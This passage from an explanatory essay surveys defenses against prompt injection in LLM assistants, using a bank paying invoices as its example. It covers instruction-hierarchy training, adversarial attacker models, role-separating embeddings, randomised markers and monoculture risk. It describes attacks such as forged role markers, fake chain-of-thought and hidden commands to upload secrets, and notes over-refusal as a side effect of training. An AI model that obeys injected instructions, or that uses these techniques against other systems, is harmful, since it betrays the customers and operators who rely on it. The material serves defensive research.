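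If a customer writes "Pay the invoice from my plumber", a system built on this principle decides on the steps from that sentence alone: open the invoice, find the amount and the account, and make one payment. Text from the invoice can fill in the amount and the account, but it can't add a second payment or an email. An instruction in the invoice to forward the customer's bank statements would have no effect, even if the system didn't recognise it as an attack, because the plan has no step that forwards anything.

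The invoice still supplies the values, so a forged one could name the wrong account or inflate the amount. Even with the steps fixed in advance, the bank would need rules about where money may go when the payment details come from an outside document. A person paying the bill by hand could fall for the same forgery.

This protection makes the assistant less flexible. A customer might ask it to follow the instructions in a letter from the landlord. The system can't plan the steps before it reads the letter, and if it chooses them based on the letter, it gives up the protection. It could ask the customer to confirm each step, but then the customer would be doing part of the work they wanted the assistant to do.

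### Comparing the defenses

The table shows where each defense sits, who can put it in place, and what an attacker can still do.

| Defense | Layer | Who can deploy it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode markers in untrusted text as ordinary tokens | tokenizer | whoever runs the model server | forged reserved tokens, if it covers tool markers too | plain words, substitute spellings, persuasive text |
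| Reject text that contains markers | tokenizer | whoever runs the model server | exact copies of the markers it covers | the same attacks, plus deliberate disruption |
| Delimiters, warnings, repeated requests | message content | any developer | nothing reliably | forged turns, invented conversations |
| Detector | between the tool and the model | any developer | attacks it recognises | persuasive text it misses; loss of whole tool results |
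| Template stripping | between the tool and the model | any developer | exact copies of known markers | slightly altered markers, plain words |
| Allowed-tools list | request schema and server | the developer sets it; the server or the developer's own code enforces it | calls to any tool not on the list | misuse of an allowed tool, misleading answers |
| Approval for new payees | application | the company running the application | payments to unknown accounts without the customer's consent | payments to known accounts, careless approvals |
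| Steps fixed before reading untrusted text, as in CaMeL | agent software | the developer of the agent | untrusted text adding or changing actions | false amounts or accounts; tasks that depend on instructions in a document |

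## Can models be trained or built to respect roles?

Software outside the model can't remove a persuasive sentence from an invoice, so the bank also depends on how its assistant has learned to treat such sentences. OpenAI has trained models to rank instructions by role since 2024, and its 2026 models resist prompt injection much better than earlier ones. It is less clear whether they do this by tracking roles or by recognising attacks. Other researchers have tried to mark untrusted text in ways an attacker can't imitate by typing, but these methods require changes to the server and sometimes to the request schema.

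### How hierarchy training began

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools.

A model that ignored everything below the system message would be useless, so the researchers distinguished lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones from those that don't. If the bank tells the assistant in the system message to help with accounts and a customer asks for answers in Spanish, the assistant should answer in Spanish. If the customer asks for someone else's balance, the assistant should ignore the request where possible and otherwise refuse.

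The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both situations. To make compatible examples, they had a model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into separate instructions. They put the instructions in different roles and trained GPT-3.5 to answer as it would have if the whole request had been in the system message.

For conflicts, they usually trained it towards the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked instruction:

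target answer = answer to (conversation − conflicting instruction)

For web browsing, another model inserted instructions into search results and was rewarded when they misled GPT-3.5. The training target was the original answer to the user's question. For tasks such as translation, the researchers added a system message telling the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the answers in which the injection still worked, then trained the model on the rest without the added message.

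The comparison model had the same training except for the hierarchy examples. Hierarchy training improved resistance by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system message. It also improved resistance to attacks deliberately left out of training by up to 34%, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser.

The ranking of roles can't easily explain the jailbreak result, because the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message. A model that simply obeyed the highest role would have followed them. The training may have made the model more likely to refuse anything that looked like an attack. The trained model also more often refused harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks and harmless questions about its system message.

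Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working. In July 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini and found that the instruction hierarchy had little effect on common prompt injections. Willison (2024) quotes Rehberger's conclusion that system instructions are "still not a security boundary".

### Rewarding the right choice

OpenAI's later work relies more on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, a grader scores them and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a set of training tasks for this purpose. They rank four roles in the order system, developer, user, tool. The set B₀ contains every possible answer, and Cᵢ contains the answers that satisfy the instructions in role i. Working down from the top role,

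Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

A lower role can therefore narrow the choice of answers but can't restore one that a higher role has excluded. Read literally, the formula is too strict when a message mixes permitted and forbidden requests. If a customer asks for a reply in Spanish and for somebody else's balance in the same message, no permitted answer satisfies both requests, so the formula drops the request for Spanish too.

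Each training task has a rule in a higher role, an empty slot for a message in a lower role, and a short program that checks whether the answer follows the rule. The rule might be to write valid JSON or never to reveal a PIN. An attacker model without safety training writes a message for the slot, tries it on the model being trained, receives the score and revises the message. The model being trained then answers the final version several times, and the program's scores determine how that model's weights change. The attacks get harder during training because the attacker revises them against a model that keeps improving.

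The researchers kept the rules easy because a low score on a hard rule might mean that the model couldn't do the task, not that it had obeyed the wrong role. They used a program as the grader because a model can learn to exploit the mistakes of a language model grader.

They trained GPT-5-Mini this way. The table gives some of the results in percent, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
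|---|---|---|
| System against user | 84 | 95 |
| Developer against user | 83 | 95 |
| System against developer | 86 | 86 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44 | 100 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88 | 91 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71 | 66 |

Average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

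Training helped the model resist users but did not improve how it handled conflicts between system and developer messages (third row), which is a reason not to treat following the hierarchy as a single skill. A hierarchy with k roles has k(k − 1)/2 pairs that can conflict, so four roles give 6 pairs and five give 10. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that published training methods stop at three or four levels and that nobody has evaluated them on every pair. It proposes a five-level method that accounts for how serious each violation is.

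Guo and colleagues also measured how easily the training teaches a model to refuse too much. Some of their training tasks contain harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. When they left these tasks out, average resistance was slightly higher, at 95.7%, so measuring resistance alone would have favored this version. But the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, making it the worse model overall.

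### People who keep trying

A model's resistance to a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that it will resist an attacker who can see an attack fail and change it. Ye and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) to show that human testers and adaptive attacks often approach 100% success against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

To test their own model, Guo and colleagues hired 127 people and paid a bounty for successful attacks, typically $510 per task, split among those who broke it. The monitor in the last row is a second copy of the model that checks each answer.

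| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After training | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The improvement held up against determined human attackers, who tried harder against the trained model but succeeded a third as often. But the success rate of 0.4% per attempt understates the risk from a patient attacker, who can keep trying. The rate per task was 11.7%. The researchers also trained an attacker model against the finished version of GPT-5-Mini, which could no longer adapt. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing during its training, though the monitor slowed the climb.

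Some extra defenses were no longer worth keeping after the model was trained. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the untrusted text had made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant to attacks with only a small loss of ability. On the trained model, such additions improved resistance less and reduced ability more, and some lowered both.

OpenAI has since put much more computing power into the attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained alongside a group of defenders. The attacker was rewarded for causing a failure, for instance through an email body or a banner on a web page. The defenders were rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so a defender that refused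 everything would not be rewarded.

GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, compared with 13% for human attackers. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a failure rate of 3.77% for indirect ones. The two tests use different attacks, but it makes sense that the indirect rate is higher, because an assistant reading an invoice has to ignore any instructions in it while still using the rest of its contents.

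### What the model may learn instead

A model might ignore a command hidden in a web page because it has identified the page as tool output, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorisation. Only role perception should protect the model against attacks unlike those in its training.

The result of one of their experiments looks a lot like memorisation. A plain command to upload secrets, hidden in a web page, worked 0% to 2% of the time on every model tested except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. When the researchers added forged reasoning to the same page, the success rate rose to 56% to 70%. If the models had ignored the command because it came from a tool, more text from the same tool shouldn't have made such a difference.

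OpenAI's training has since reduced this weakness. An early version of GPT-Red found a group of attacks that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop doesn't show what the model learned, since it would also occur if the model had only added fake reasoning to the patterns it recognises.

Tests on attacks left out of training give better evidence of role perception. GPT-5-Mini improved against several of these attacks, including fake system messages that gave authority to the attacker. But when Edelman and colleagues trained one model to resist misleading content, it remained completely vulnerable to imitation markers. Training on a wide variety of attacks seems to generalise further than training on one kind, though neither result rules out memorisation.

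Models can also learn a rule that happens to match roles in the training data. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), as Zhan and colleagues summarise it, found that fine-tuned models identified roles from the type of task and from how near the text was to the start. A model can learn to rely on position if the trusted instruction always comes first in training, because obeying the earliest instruction then scores just as well as reading the role markers. The difference appears only when a real system message arrives late or an attacker's text arrives early.

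Wang and colleagues countered the shortcut by marking role boundaries in the position numbers, which tell a model where each token is in the sequence. For example, if the bank's rules occupy positions 1 to 40, the customer's question could begin at 141 instead of 41, leaving a gap between the two roles. The customer can type any words but can't choose the position numbers of those words.

Conflicts over simple things, such as the format of an answer, also show how weak roles can be. Ye and colleagues cite *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) among studies in which moving an instruction to a different role often left the output unchanged. Similarly, Llama 3.1 gave little weight to system messages in tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues. Researchers also use role probes because behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model misidentified the roles or identified them correctly but didn't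 give the system message priority.

Some of what models learn about roles is unplanned. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary training data contains many saved conversations in which the assistant follows the system message. A model trained on them will tend to trust system messages even without hierarchy training. It can also pick up accidental patterns, such as where system messages usually appear.

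### Separating instructions from data

The instruction hierarchy changes only how the model is trained to interpret the prompt, while StruQ, short for "structured queries", also changes the prompt's format. An application sends its instruction and the untrusted data in two separate parts. The server puts reserved separators between them and removes any imitation separators from the data. In training, the model learns to ignore instructions in the data part.

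SecAlign keeps this separation but trains on pairs of answers to the same injected prompt, one responding to the original task and one following the injected instruction. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Meta SecAlign adds a role called "input" to Llama's chat template, so untrusted text no longer has to share a role with the user.

Wallace and colleagues object that StruQ teaches a model to ignore every instruction in the data, whereas their own method lets it follow compatible ones. The bank would probably prefer StruQ's rule for a supplier's invoice, but the rule would be wrong for a customer who asks the assistant to follow the steps in a letter from their landlord. The objection is weaker for tools, because Wallace and colleagues also trained their model never to follow instructions in tool results, and listed this as something to refine.

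All these methods mark the edges of the untrusted text. Two others mark every token in it, by changing the vectors that enter the model. If E(t) is the usual vector for token t, then

ordinary model: x = E(t)

instructional segment embeddings: x = E(t) + s(role)

ASIDE, for data: x = R · E(t)

where s(role) is a learned vector for each role and R is a fixed rotation. ASIDE leaves the vectors for instructions as they were. The word "transfer" would therefore enter the model as one vector when the customer types it and as another when it appears in an invoice.

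Segment embeddings and ASIDE can, in principle, defeat attacks that replace reserved markers with ordinary tokens. Zhan and colleagues found ordinary tokens whose vectors worked almost as well as those of the markers, so escaping the markers didn't stop an attacker who searched for substitutes. With either design, substitutes in an invoice would be marked as untrusted, like the rest of its text. The model still has to learn what the mark means, and an attacker can search for words that make it ignore the mark. Zhan and colleagues note that recent defenses frequently fail against adaptive attacks, so a low success rate against a fixed list of injections isn't enough to show that any of these designs works.

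A more drastic option is to give trusted and untrusted text incompatible sets of tokens, so that the same word has a different number in each. A complete second set would double the vocabulary, which for Qwen3 means training about 150,000 more entries. The AI security company Preamble obtained a patent on this approach in 2024. Developers might therefore need a licence, or at least legal advice, which could deter them from using it.

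The table lists what a provider would have to change. Every method also requires training the model on the new format.

| Method | Request schema | Serving code |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy training | nothing, if the roles already exist | nothing |
| StruQ and SecAlign | separate instruction and data parts | add separators and remove imitations from the data |
| Meta SecAlign | an "input" role, or a rule for which messages become input | a template with markers for the new role |
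| Gaps in position numbers | nothing, if the roles already exist | assign the altered positions |
| Segment embeddings | a label for any text that needs its own role | pass a role along with every token |
| ASIDE | a label that separates data from instructions | pass that label with every token and rotate the data's vectors |

Passing a role with every token is harder than it sounds. As with escaping, the server would have to encode each message separately, and it would also have to keep a second list alongside the tokens:

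tokens: t₁, t₂, t₃, …

roles: r₁, r₂, r₃, …

Hierarchy training needs none of this, which helps explain why it appeals to a company with millions of existing API customers. Its drawback is that the model has to infer each token's role from the markers and the surrounding text.

### The latest figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override a higher role.

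Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran its own set of 1,810 attacks for OpenAI. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

It's tempting to convert one kind of figure into the other. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

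1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to OpenAI's own test and compares the result with Gray Swan's.

| Model | Failure per attempt, OpenAI's test | Implied for 15 attempts | Gray Swan's estimate for 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 44% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 3% | 8.5% |

The formula gives too high a number for the older model and too low a number for the newer one, so no simple correction would make the two tests agree. The tests use different attacks, and attempts at the same scenario aren't really independent, because a scenario that resists one attack may well resist the next. OpenAI's internal test also uses attacks from GPT-Red, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with the same approach, so the internal score may overstate the model's resistance. Gray Swan's attacks came from its own competitions, so I find the threefold improvement on its test more convincing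 than the internal score of 99.79%.

In another test, an agent could find unauthorised instructions on a simulated message board while browsing. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never followed them and engaged with the board in only 27% of runs, though both models almost always found it.

Similar problems affect any comparison between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One company might count single attempts, while another counts scenarios broken after many attempts. The result also depends on whether the attacker can adapt, which tools the agent has, and whether separate safeguards are running. For example, Gray Swan tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards enabled, while OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without them. The bank would learn more by running the same attacks on each model in its own application than by comparing percentages from three system cards.

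Resistance also doesn't always carry over to the next release. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse and adjusted how readily the two new models refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks aren't the same as prompt injection, but a bank that upgrades its model should repeat its tests for both.

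### A new role has to reach the model

If the bank switches to a model trained with an "input" role and gives every invoice that label, each step between the bank's software and the model has to preserve it. A gateway that doesn't recognise the role might reject the request, which would at least alert the bank. It might instead relabel the invoice as a user message so that the request goes through.

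The bank's model has learned to ignore instructions in the input role and follow those in the user role. If the invoice were relabelled as a user message, this training would lead the model to follow an instruction in it. A wrong label can therefore do more damage when a model respects roles more reliably. *When Context Gets Root* calls correct labelling a security requirement for this reason.

The chat template can lose the role too. If a volunteer's copy of the model comes with the standard Llama template, which has no markers for input, the server has to either fail or put the input text somewhere else. With segment embeddings, a server that doesn't pass the list of roles would leave out the role signal, even though the prompt text looked correct.

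A model may also receive a role correctly without having learned what it means. Adding "input" to a shared request schema would take one line, but every provider would then have to train its models on conflicts involving that role. The training examples would need to place the role both early and late in conversations, or the model might learn to recognize it by its usual position instead of its marker. They would also need to include harmless documents full of imperative sentences, such as recipes and payment terms, so that the model doesn't refuse to read them. Existing roles have an advantage because models have already seen them in many saved conversations.

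The training can also interfere with legitimate uses of the interface. Some Claude models, for example, may ignore a real system message placed directly after a tool result. Before relying on a new role, the bank would need to test that the model ignores instructions in an invoice but still follows the bank's own messages placed next to it. Both tests would need to go through the same gateway and server that customers use, because a test sent straight to the model would not show whether the role label is lost along that route.

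## Would a stricter common standard harden models or make them fail together?

The bank can test whether an invoice still has its label when it reaches the bank's own model, but it can't make every gateway and provider preserve the label. A common standard could require them to. Attackers would then know how every compliant service handles untrusted text, and a mistake in the standard could expose all those services at once.

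### The case for a standard

Some weaknesses in today's systems are plain mistakes. Zhan and colleagues found that the usual tokenizer setting leaves many models' tool markers unprotected. Gateways also move or relabel system messages because no shared rule forbids it. A standard could forbid servers from turning message text into reserved tokens. A tester could check this by sending messages that contain the spelling of every reserved token and looking for those tokens' ID numbers in the tokenized result. A provider that keeps its tokens private could let an auditor run the test.

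The US Air Force faced a similar choice in 2007, when it planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Fred Schneider (2008) reports on a workshop about the plan in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. The workshop concluded that uniformity would protect against configuration attacks, which exploit how an administrator or user has set up a machine. Experts can get one configuration right more reliably than thousands of people can each configure their own machines. Participants believed that such attacks were common but had no data to confirm it. A protective tokenizer setting that is off by default is the same kind of weakness.

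A standard would also reduce translation between formats, which can lose a message's role or position. Developers need n(n − 1) one-way converters to connect n request formats directly, or 20 for five formats. Converting those five through one common format takes 10, and developers would need none if every provider accepted the common format natively.

Under a stricter common standard, providers could share training data and evaluations as well as code. A small developer could train on a common set of conflicts between roles instead of inventing its own, and the bank could compare models on one evaluation instead of relying on three incompatible system cards. When someone found a gap in the rules, one correction would reach every provider that followed them.

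### The case against

Attackers put more effort into a target that gives them more victims. Schneider calls standards "a form of monoculture" for this reason, and adds that running different software doesn't help when the flaw is in the meaning of the interface, because every correct implementation has it. If a standard gave system messages absolute priority and also let applications relay a customer's words in them, every model that followed the standard faithfully would give those words too much authority.

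Training on the same examples could give models the same weaknesses, even if unrelated companies built them. Developers would also have a reason to train for the common evaluation. If they did, a high score would be little evidence that a model resists attacks the evaluation doesn't cover.

The most practical danger may be overconfidence. Expected loss depends on both the chance of a successful attack and the damage the assistant can do. If a standard halved that chance and a bank then doubled the amount its assistant could pay out, the bank's expected loss would not fall. David C warns organisations to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection, and a certificate of compliance could easily encourage the belief that the problem has been solved.

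### Ten services and one attack

Suppose ten banks each run an assistant, and a given attack has a 10% chance of working on each one. The attack breaks one assistant on average, however much the ten have in common. But how much they have in common affects how likely they are to fail together.

| Flaws | Average failures | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
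| All separate | 1 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| A tenth of each service's risk shared | 1 | 62% | 1 in 100 |
| All shared | 1 | 10% | 1 in 10 |

If the services' flaws are separate, the chance that all ten fail is 10% to the tenth power, or 1 in 10 billion. In the middle row, the attack has a 1% chance of hitting a flaw that all ten share, and separate flaws account for the other nine percentage points of each service's risk. The shared flaw makes total failure 100 million times more likely. Services that are mostly different can therefore still have a substantial risk of failing together.

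But whether shared flaws are worse depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who needs to rob any one bank has a 65% chance of success if the banks have separate flaws and a 10% chance if they share the same ones. Someone who wants to disrupt every bank at once would much prefer shared flaws.

The figure of one in ten billion also assumes a single attack. Separate flaws delay total failure but don't prevent it if an attacker keeps inventing new attacks. If each new attack has a fresh 10% chance against each service, breaking all ten takes about 28 attempts on average when the flaws are separate and 10 when they are shared. A thief who needs only one victim succeeds after an average of 1.5 attempts when the flaws are separate and 10 when they are shared.

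Attackers can also adapt an attack that already works. If building it takes D hours and adapting it to another service takes A hours, then

cost of attacking ten different services = D + 9A

If D is 100 hours and A is 20, differences between the services raise the total time needed from 100 hours to 280. If A is one hour, the total is only 109 hours. Differences in public role markers add very little time, because Chang and colleagues could put several models' markers into one injected text.

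Defenders save work when flaws are shared. Let F be the hours needed to write and test a fix and I the hours needed to install it at one service. On average, each attack then causes this much work:

separate flaws: F + I

shared flaws: 0.1 × (F + 10I) = 0.1F + I

If F is 40 and I is 2, that is 42 hours compared with 6. This saving is realistic for a tokenizer or gateway that many services use, but much less so for a model's learned behavior, because developers can't copy a fix from one model's weights into another's. Each developer would have to retrain its own model, even if they all used the same new examples.

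A standard should also make each service harder to attack, which could outweigh the harm from services failing together. Suppose it cut each service's risk from 10% to 5% but left all ten services with the same flaws. The average number of failures would halve, but all ten services would fail together in one attack out of 20. The standard would still reduce the expected damage as long as ten simultaneous failures did less than twice the damage of ten failures at different times. That seems likely for leaked chat histories but may not be true for payments, because customers of a broken bank can switch to another only if the other still works.

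### The argument over Windows

Security specialists have debated the same question about operating systems. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance endangered society. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws, and spare computers running the same software offered no protection. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should have more than half of the installed base in a critical industry or a government. A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases published the report.

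The networking specialist Scott Bradner (2004) replied with a calculation similar to the ten-service example. If an organisation used machines from ten vendors that shared no code, any one flaw would put only about 10% of the machines at risk. But Bradner doubted that anyone could find more than three suitable vendors, and called the warning "accurate but irrelevant". That objection is weaker for language models, because at least ten developers now offer capable models that accept similar requests.

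Others objected to the cost of diversity. In Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, Aucsmith points out that an airline standardises its aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, even though a design defect could then ground the whole fleet. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2010) agreed that the 2003 report, which he had co-written, had played down this cost. One system that experts have locked down is safer than two that less skilled people run. Two varieties are also little better than one, and an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest part. A bank that sent some customers to a second, less resistant model would likewise give attackers an easier way in.

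Schneier also noted that computers running the same software are never identical in practice. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because the others had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. Two banks whose assistants use the same model may likewise give them different tools and payment limits, so an attack that fools both assistants may cost one bank thousands of pounds and the other nothing.

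The economics of monoculture helps explain why banks might still end up too alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, that firm would often get its own first choice, which can be better on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings err, an algorithm can be accurate enough for both firms to choose it even though they would hire better people if both ranked candidates themselves.

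The proof depends on competition for candidates and includes no attacker, so it doesn't show that a shared chat standard would do harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare even in the hiring market it models. But the same incentive applies to model security. A bank choosing the most resistant model considers its own losses, but has little reason to consider the added chance that every bank will fail on the same day.

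### How alike are the failures of different models?

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure shared failure as

homogenization = observed rate at which all systems fail ÷ rate expected if failures were independent

A score of 1 means no more shared failure than expected by chance. In the example, the ten services would score 1 with separate flaws, 100 million with the small overlap and 1 billion with fully shared flaws. Dividing by the expected rate lets researchers compare accurate systems with inaccurate ones, since inaccurate systems would often fail together by chance.

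Their experiments concern people whom several automated systems all misjudge, such as a job applicant whom every employer rejects. Training the systems on the same data reliably made their failures more alike. Building them on the same pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how the developers adapted it. These results are a reason to worry more about common training data than about a common request schema, though the experiments didn't involve attacks.

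A more direct measure comes from Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They count how many distinct attacks an attacker needs:

systemic robustness = fewest attacks that together break a chosen share of the models ÷ number of models

If one attack breaks all ten services, the score is 0.1. If each service needs its own, the score is 1.

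In one experiment, researchers trained 20 varied image classifiers to read handwritten digits, then trained them further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the classifiers fell substantially, but the success rate against individual classifiers barely changed, so testing each one separately would have missed the new risk. Groups of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus 4.6 also had lower estimated scores than the groups they came from.

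This study shows that models from different companies can become vulnerable to the same attacks through training, even if their markers never change. However, its attacks require full access to the models, which someone attacking a hosted service wouldn't have, and its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chat format.

This also matters within a single application. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model may all fail on the same prompt, and that their agreement then looks like confirmation. Guo and colleagues did reduce successful attacks by adding a second copy of a model as a monitor, but the bank shouldn't multiply the two copies' failure rates as if they were independent.

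### Telephones, databases and web servers

For decades, much of the long-distance telephone network carried its control signals as tones in the same channel as callers' voices. A caller who played the right tone could take control of a line and avoid paying. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals into a separate channel that callers couldn't reach.

The chat template combines roles and messages into one sequence before the model reads them, so the role fields in a request schema don't provide that separate channel. Designs that attach a role to every token preserve more of the separation. Even then, everything in a model's input can influence its answer, whereas a telephone switch takes commands only from the control channel. Separation also isn't enough if the wrong people can send commands through the control channel. Attackers who gained access to the signalling network between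 telephone companies could intercept calls and texts because that network did little to check who was sending commands. A gateway that labels an invoice as the customer's message would create a similar vulnerability.

The history of SQL injection is more encouraging for standardizers. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few sites were protected. Better defaults and methods followed, and the attacks are now rare. Parameterised queries succeeded because databases have a parser, a program that applies a fixed grammar, but models have no such component.

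David C therefore prefers to compare a model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the harm they can do. On this view, a standard presented as the equivalent of a parameterised query would mislead its users.

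Escaping also protects only the layer it was designed for. Handlebars, a program that fills in web page templates, normally escapes characters with a special meaning in HTML. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines the assumption that this also protects prompts built with Handlebars. HTML escaping doesn't change a role marker made of ordinary words, such as "Human:" in Grok-2's template, because those characters are harmless in a web page. A standard would have to state which program escapes the text and what will read the result.

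In HTTP request smuggling, an attacker sends a message whose length two web servers calculate differently. The front server checks the message as a single request and passes it to the second server, which ends the request early and treats the rest as the start of another request that the front server never checked. Later versions of the HTTP standard specify which length takes priority and advise treating a conflict as an error, but smuggling continued because some programs still interpreted messages differently.

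Of the three comparisons, this one applies best to the path between an application and a model. A detector may treat a forged marker as harmless characters while the tokenizer turns it into a reserved token, and a gateway may move a message that the model's provider would have left in place. A standard could define one correct reading for all these programs and include tests for it. It couldn't do the same for the model, because two models can receive identical tokens and attribute them to different speakers without either breaking a grammar rule that a test could check.

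### Markers an attacker can't predict

The Air Force workshop proposed combining uniform software with automatic diversity. Windows Vista already did this by loading parts of the operating system at random memory addresses, so an attack written for fixed addresses would usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. The workshop's organisers call this combination "a very sensible defense" in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009). But according to the workshop report, it works only with some probability, turns break-ins into outages, and needs random values that stay secret.

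For a chat application, the equivalent is to surround untrusted text with markers that change for every request. Someone who planted an instruction in an invoice last week can't know today's marker, so they can't imitate the end of the untrusted section. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, tested this as an improvement on an earlier defense that picked its markers from a public pool of 84. Their version computes

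marker = fixed label + first 24 characters of hash(label, time, session, random number)

Each of the 24 characters has 16 possible values, which gives about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model and attack | Markers from the pool | New markers each time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, disguised spelling with urgent wording | 88 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, same attack | 45 | 38 |
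| Llama 3.3 70B, manipulation of the context | 9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction split into pieces | 87 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, several methods combined | 40 | 20 |

The differences on DeepSeek and in the last row are both small enough to be chance. The last row comes from only 30 attempts with each kind of marker.

The large drops on Llama probably don't come from secrecy. The attacks were fixed texts, and no markers leaked in any of the runs behind the table, so the attacker had no stolen marker to exploit in either column. Llama may respond better to the new markers because they look different from the old ones. A test with one unchanging marker in the new style would show how much unpredictability contributes to the drops.

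Dorzhiev and Liu also found that Llama repeated its markers every time an attack prompted it to. A marker that expires after one request limits the damage. But an agent may make many requests during one task, and if it kept the same marker throughout, a malicious page could extract the marker and a later page could use it. Changing the markers around old messages would prevent that, but it would also change the start of the prompt, so the provider could no longer reuse its cached work.

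The more basic problem is that the model has never seen today's marker. Zhan and colleagues' attacks worked much less well with invented markers than with real ones, which suggests that much of a marker's influence comes from training. A defender's invented marker lacks that influence too, so the prompt has to explain what it means, and the model has to follow the explanation while reading text designed to make it do something else.

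A developer could train a model to rely on secret markers by using a new random string in every example. Each example would include the string in a trusted message, along with forged sections that use the wrong string. The model would have to learn to compare strings instead of memorising one. Dorzhiev and Liu changed only the prompt, so their results don't show how well this would work. Even if the training worked perfectly, it would teach the model only to find where the invoice ends, not to decide whether to ignore a request inside it.

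### Common meanings, different markers

A possible compromise is to standardize the request schema and the meaning of each role, and let developers keep their own markers. Both sides of the Windows argument supported something similar. Geer and colleagues wanted different operating systems to work together through published interfaces and common standards. In *Monoculture*, Aucsmith describes standard interfaces with varied defenses as the normal state of computing.

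The compromise would give the bank's fraud order the same rank on every service, which it currently lacks. It would also take less work than adopting common markers, because developers wouldn't have to retrain their models on a new template. But different markers would provide little security. Differences in how developers train their models and which separate safeguards they run would be more useful.

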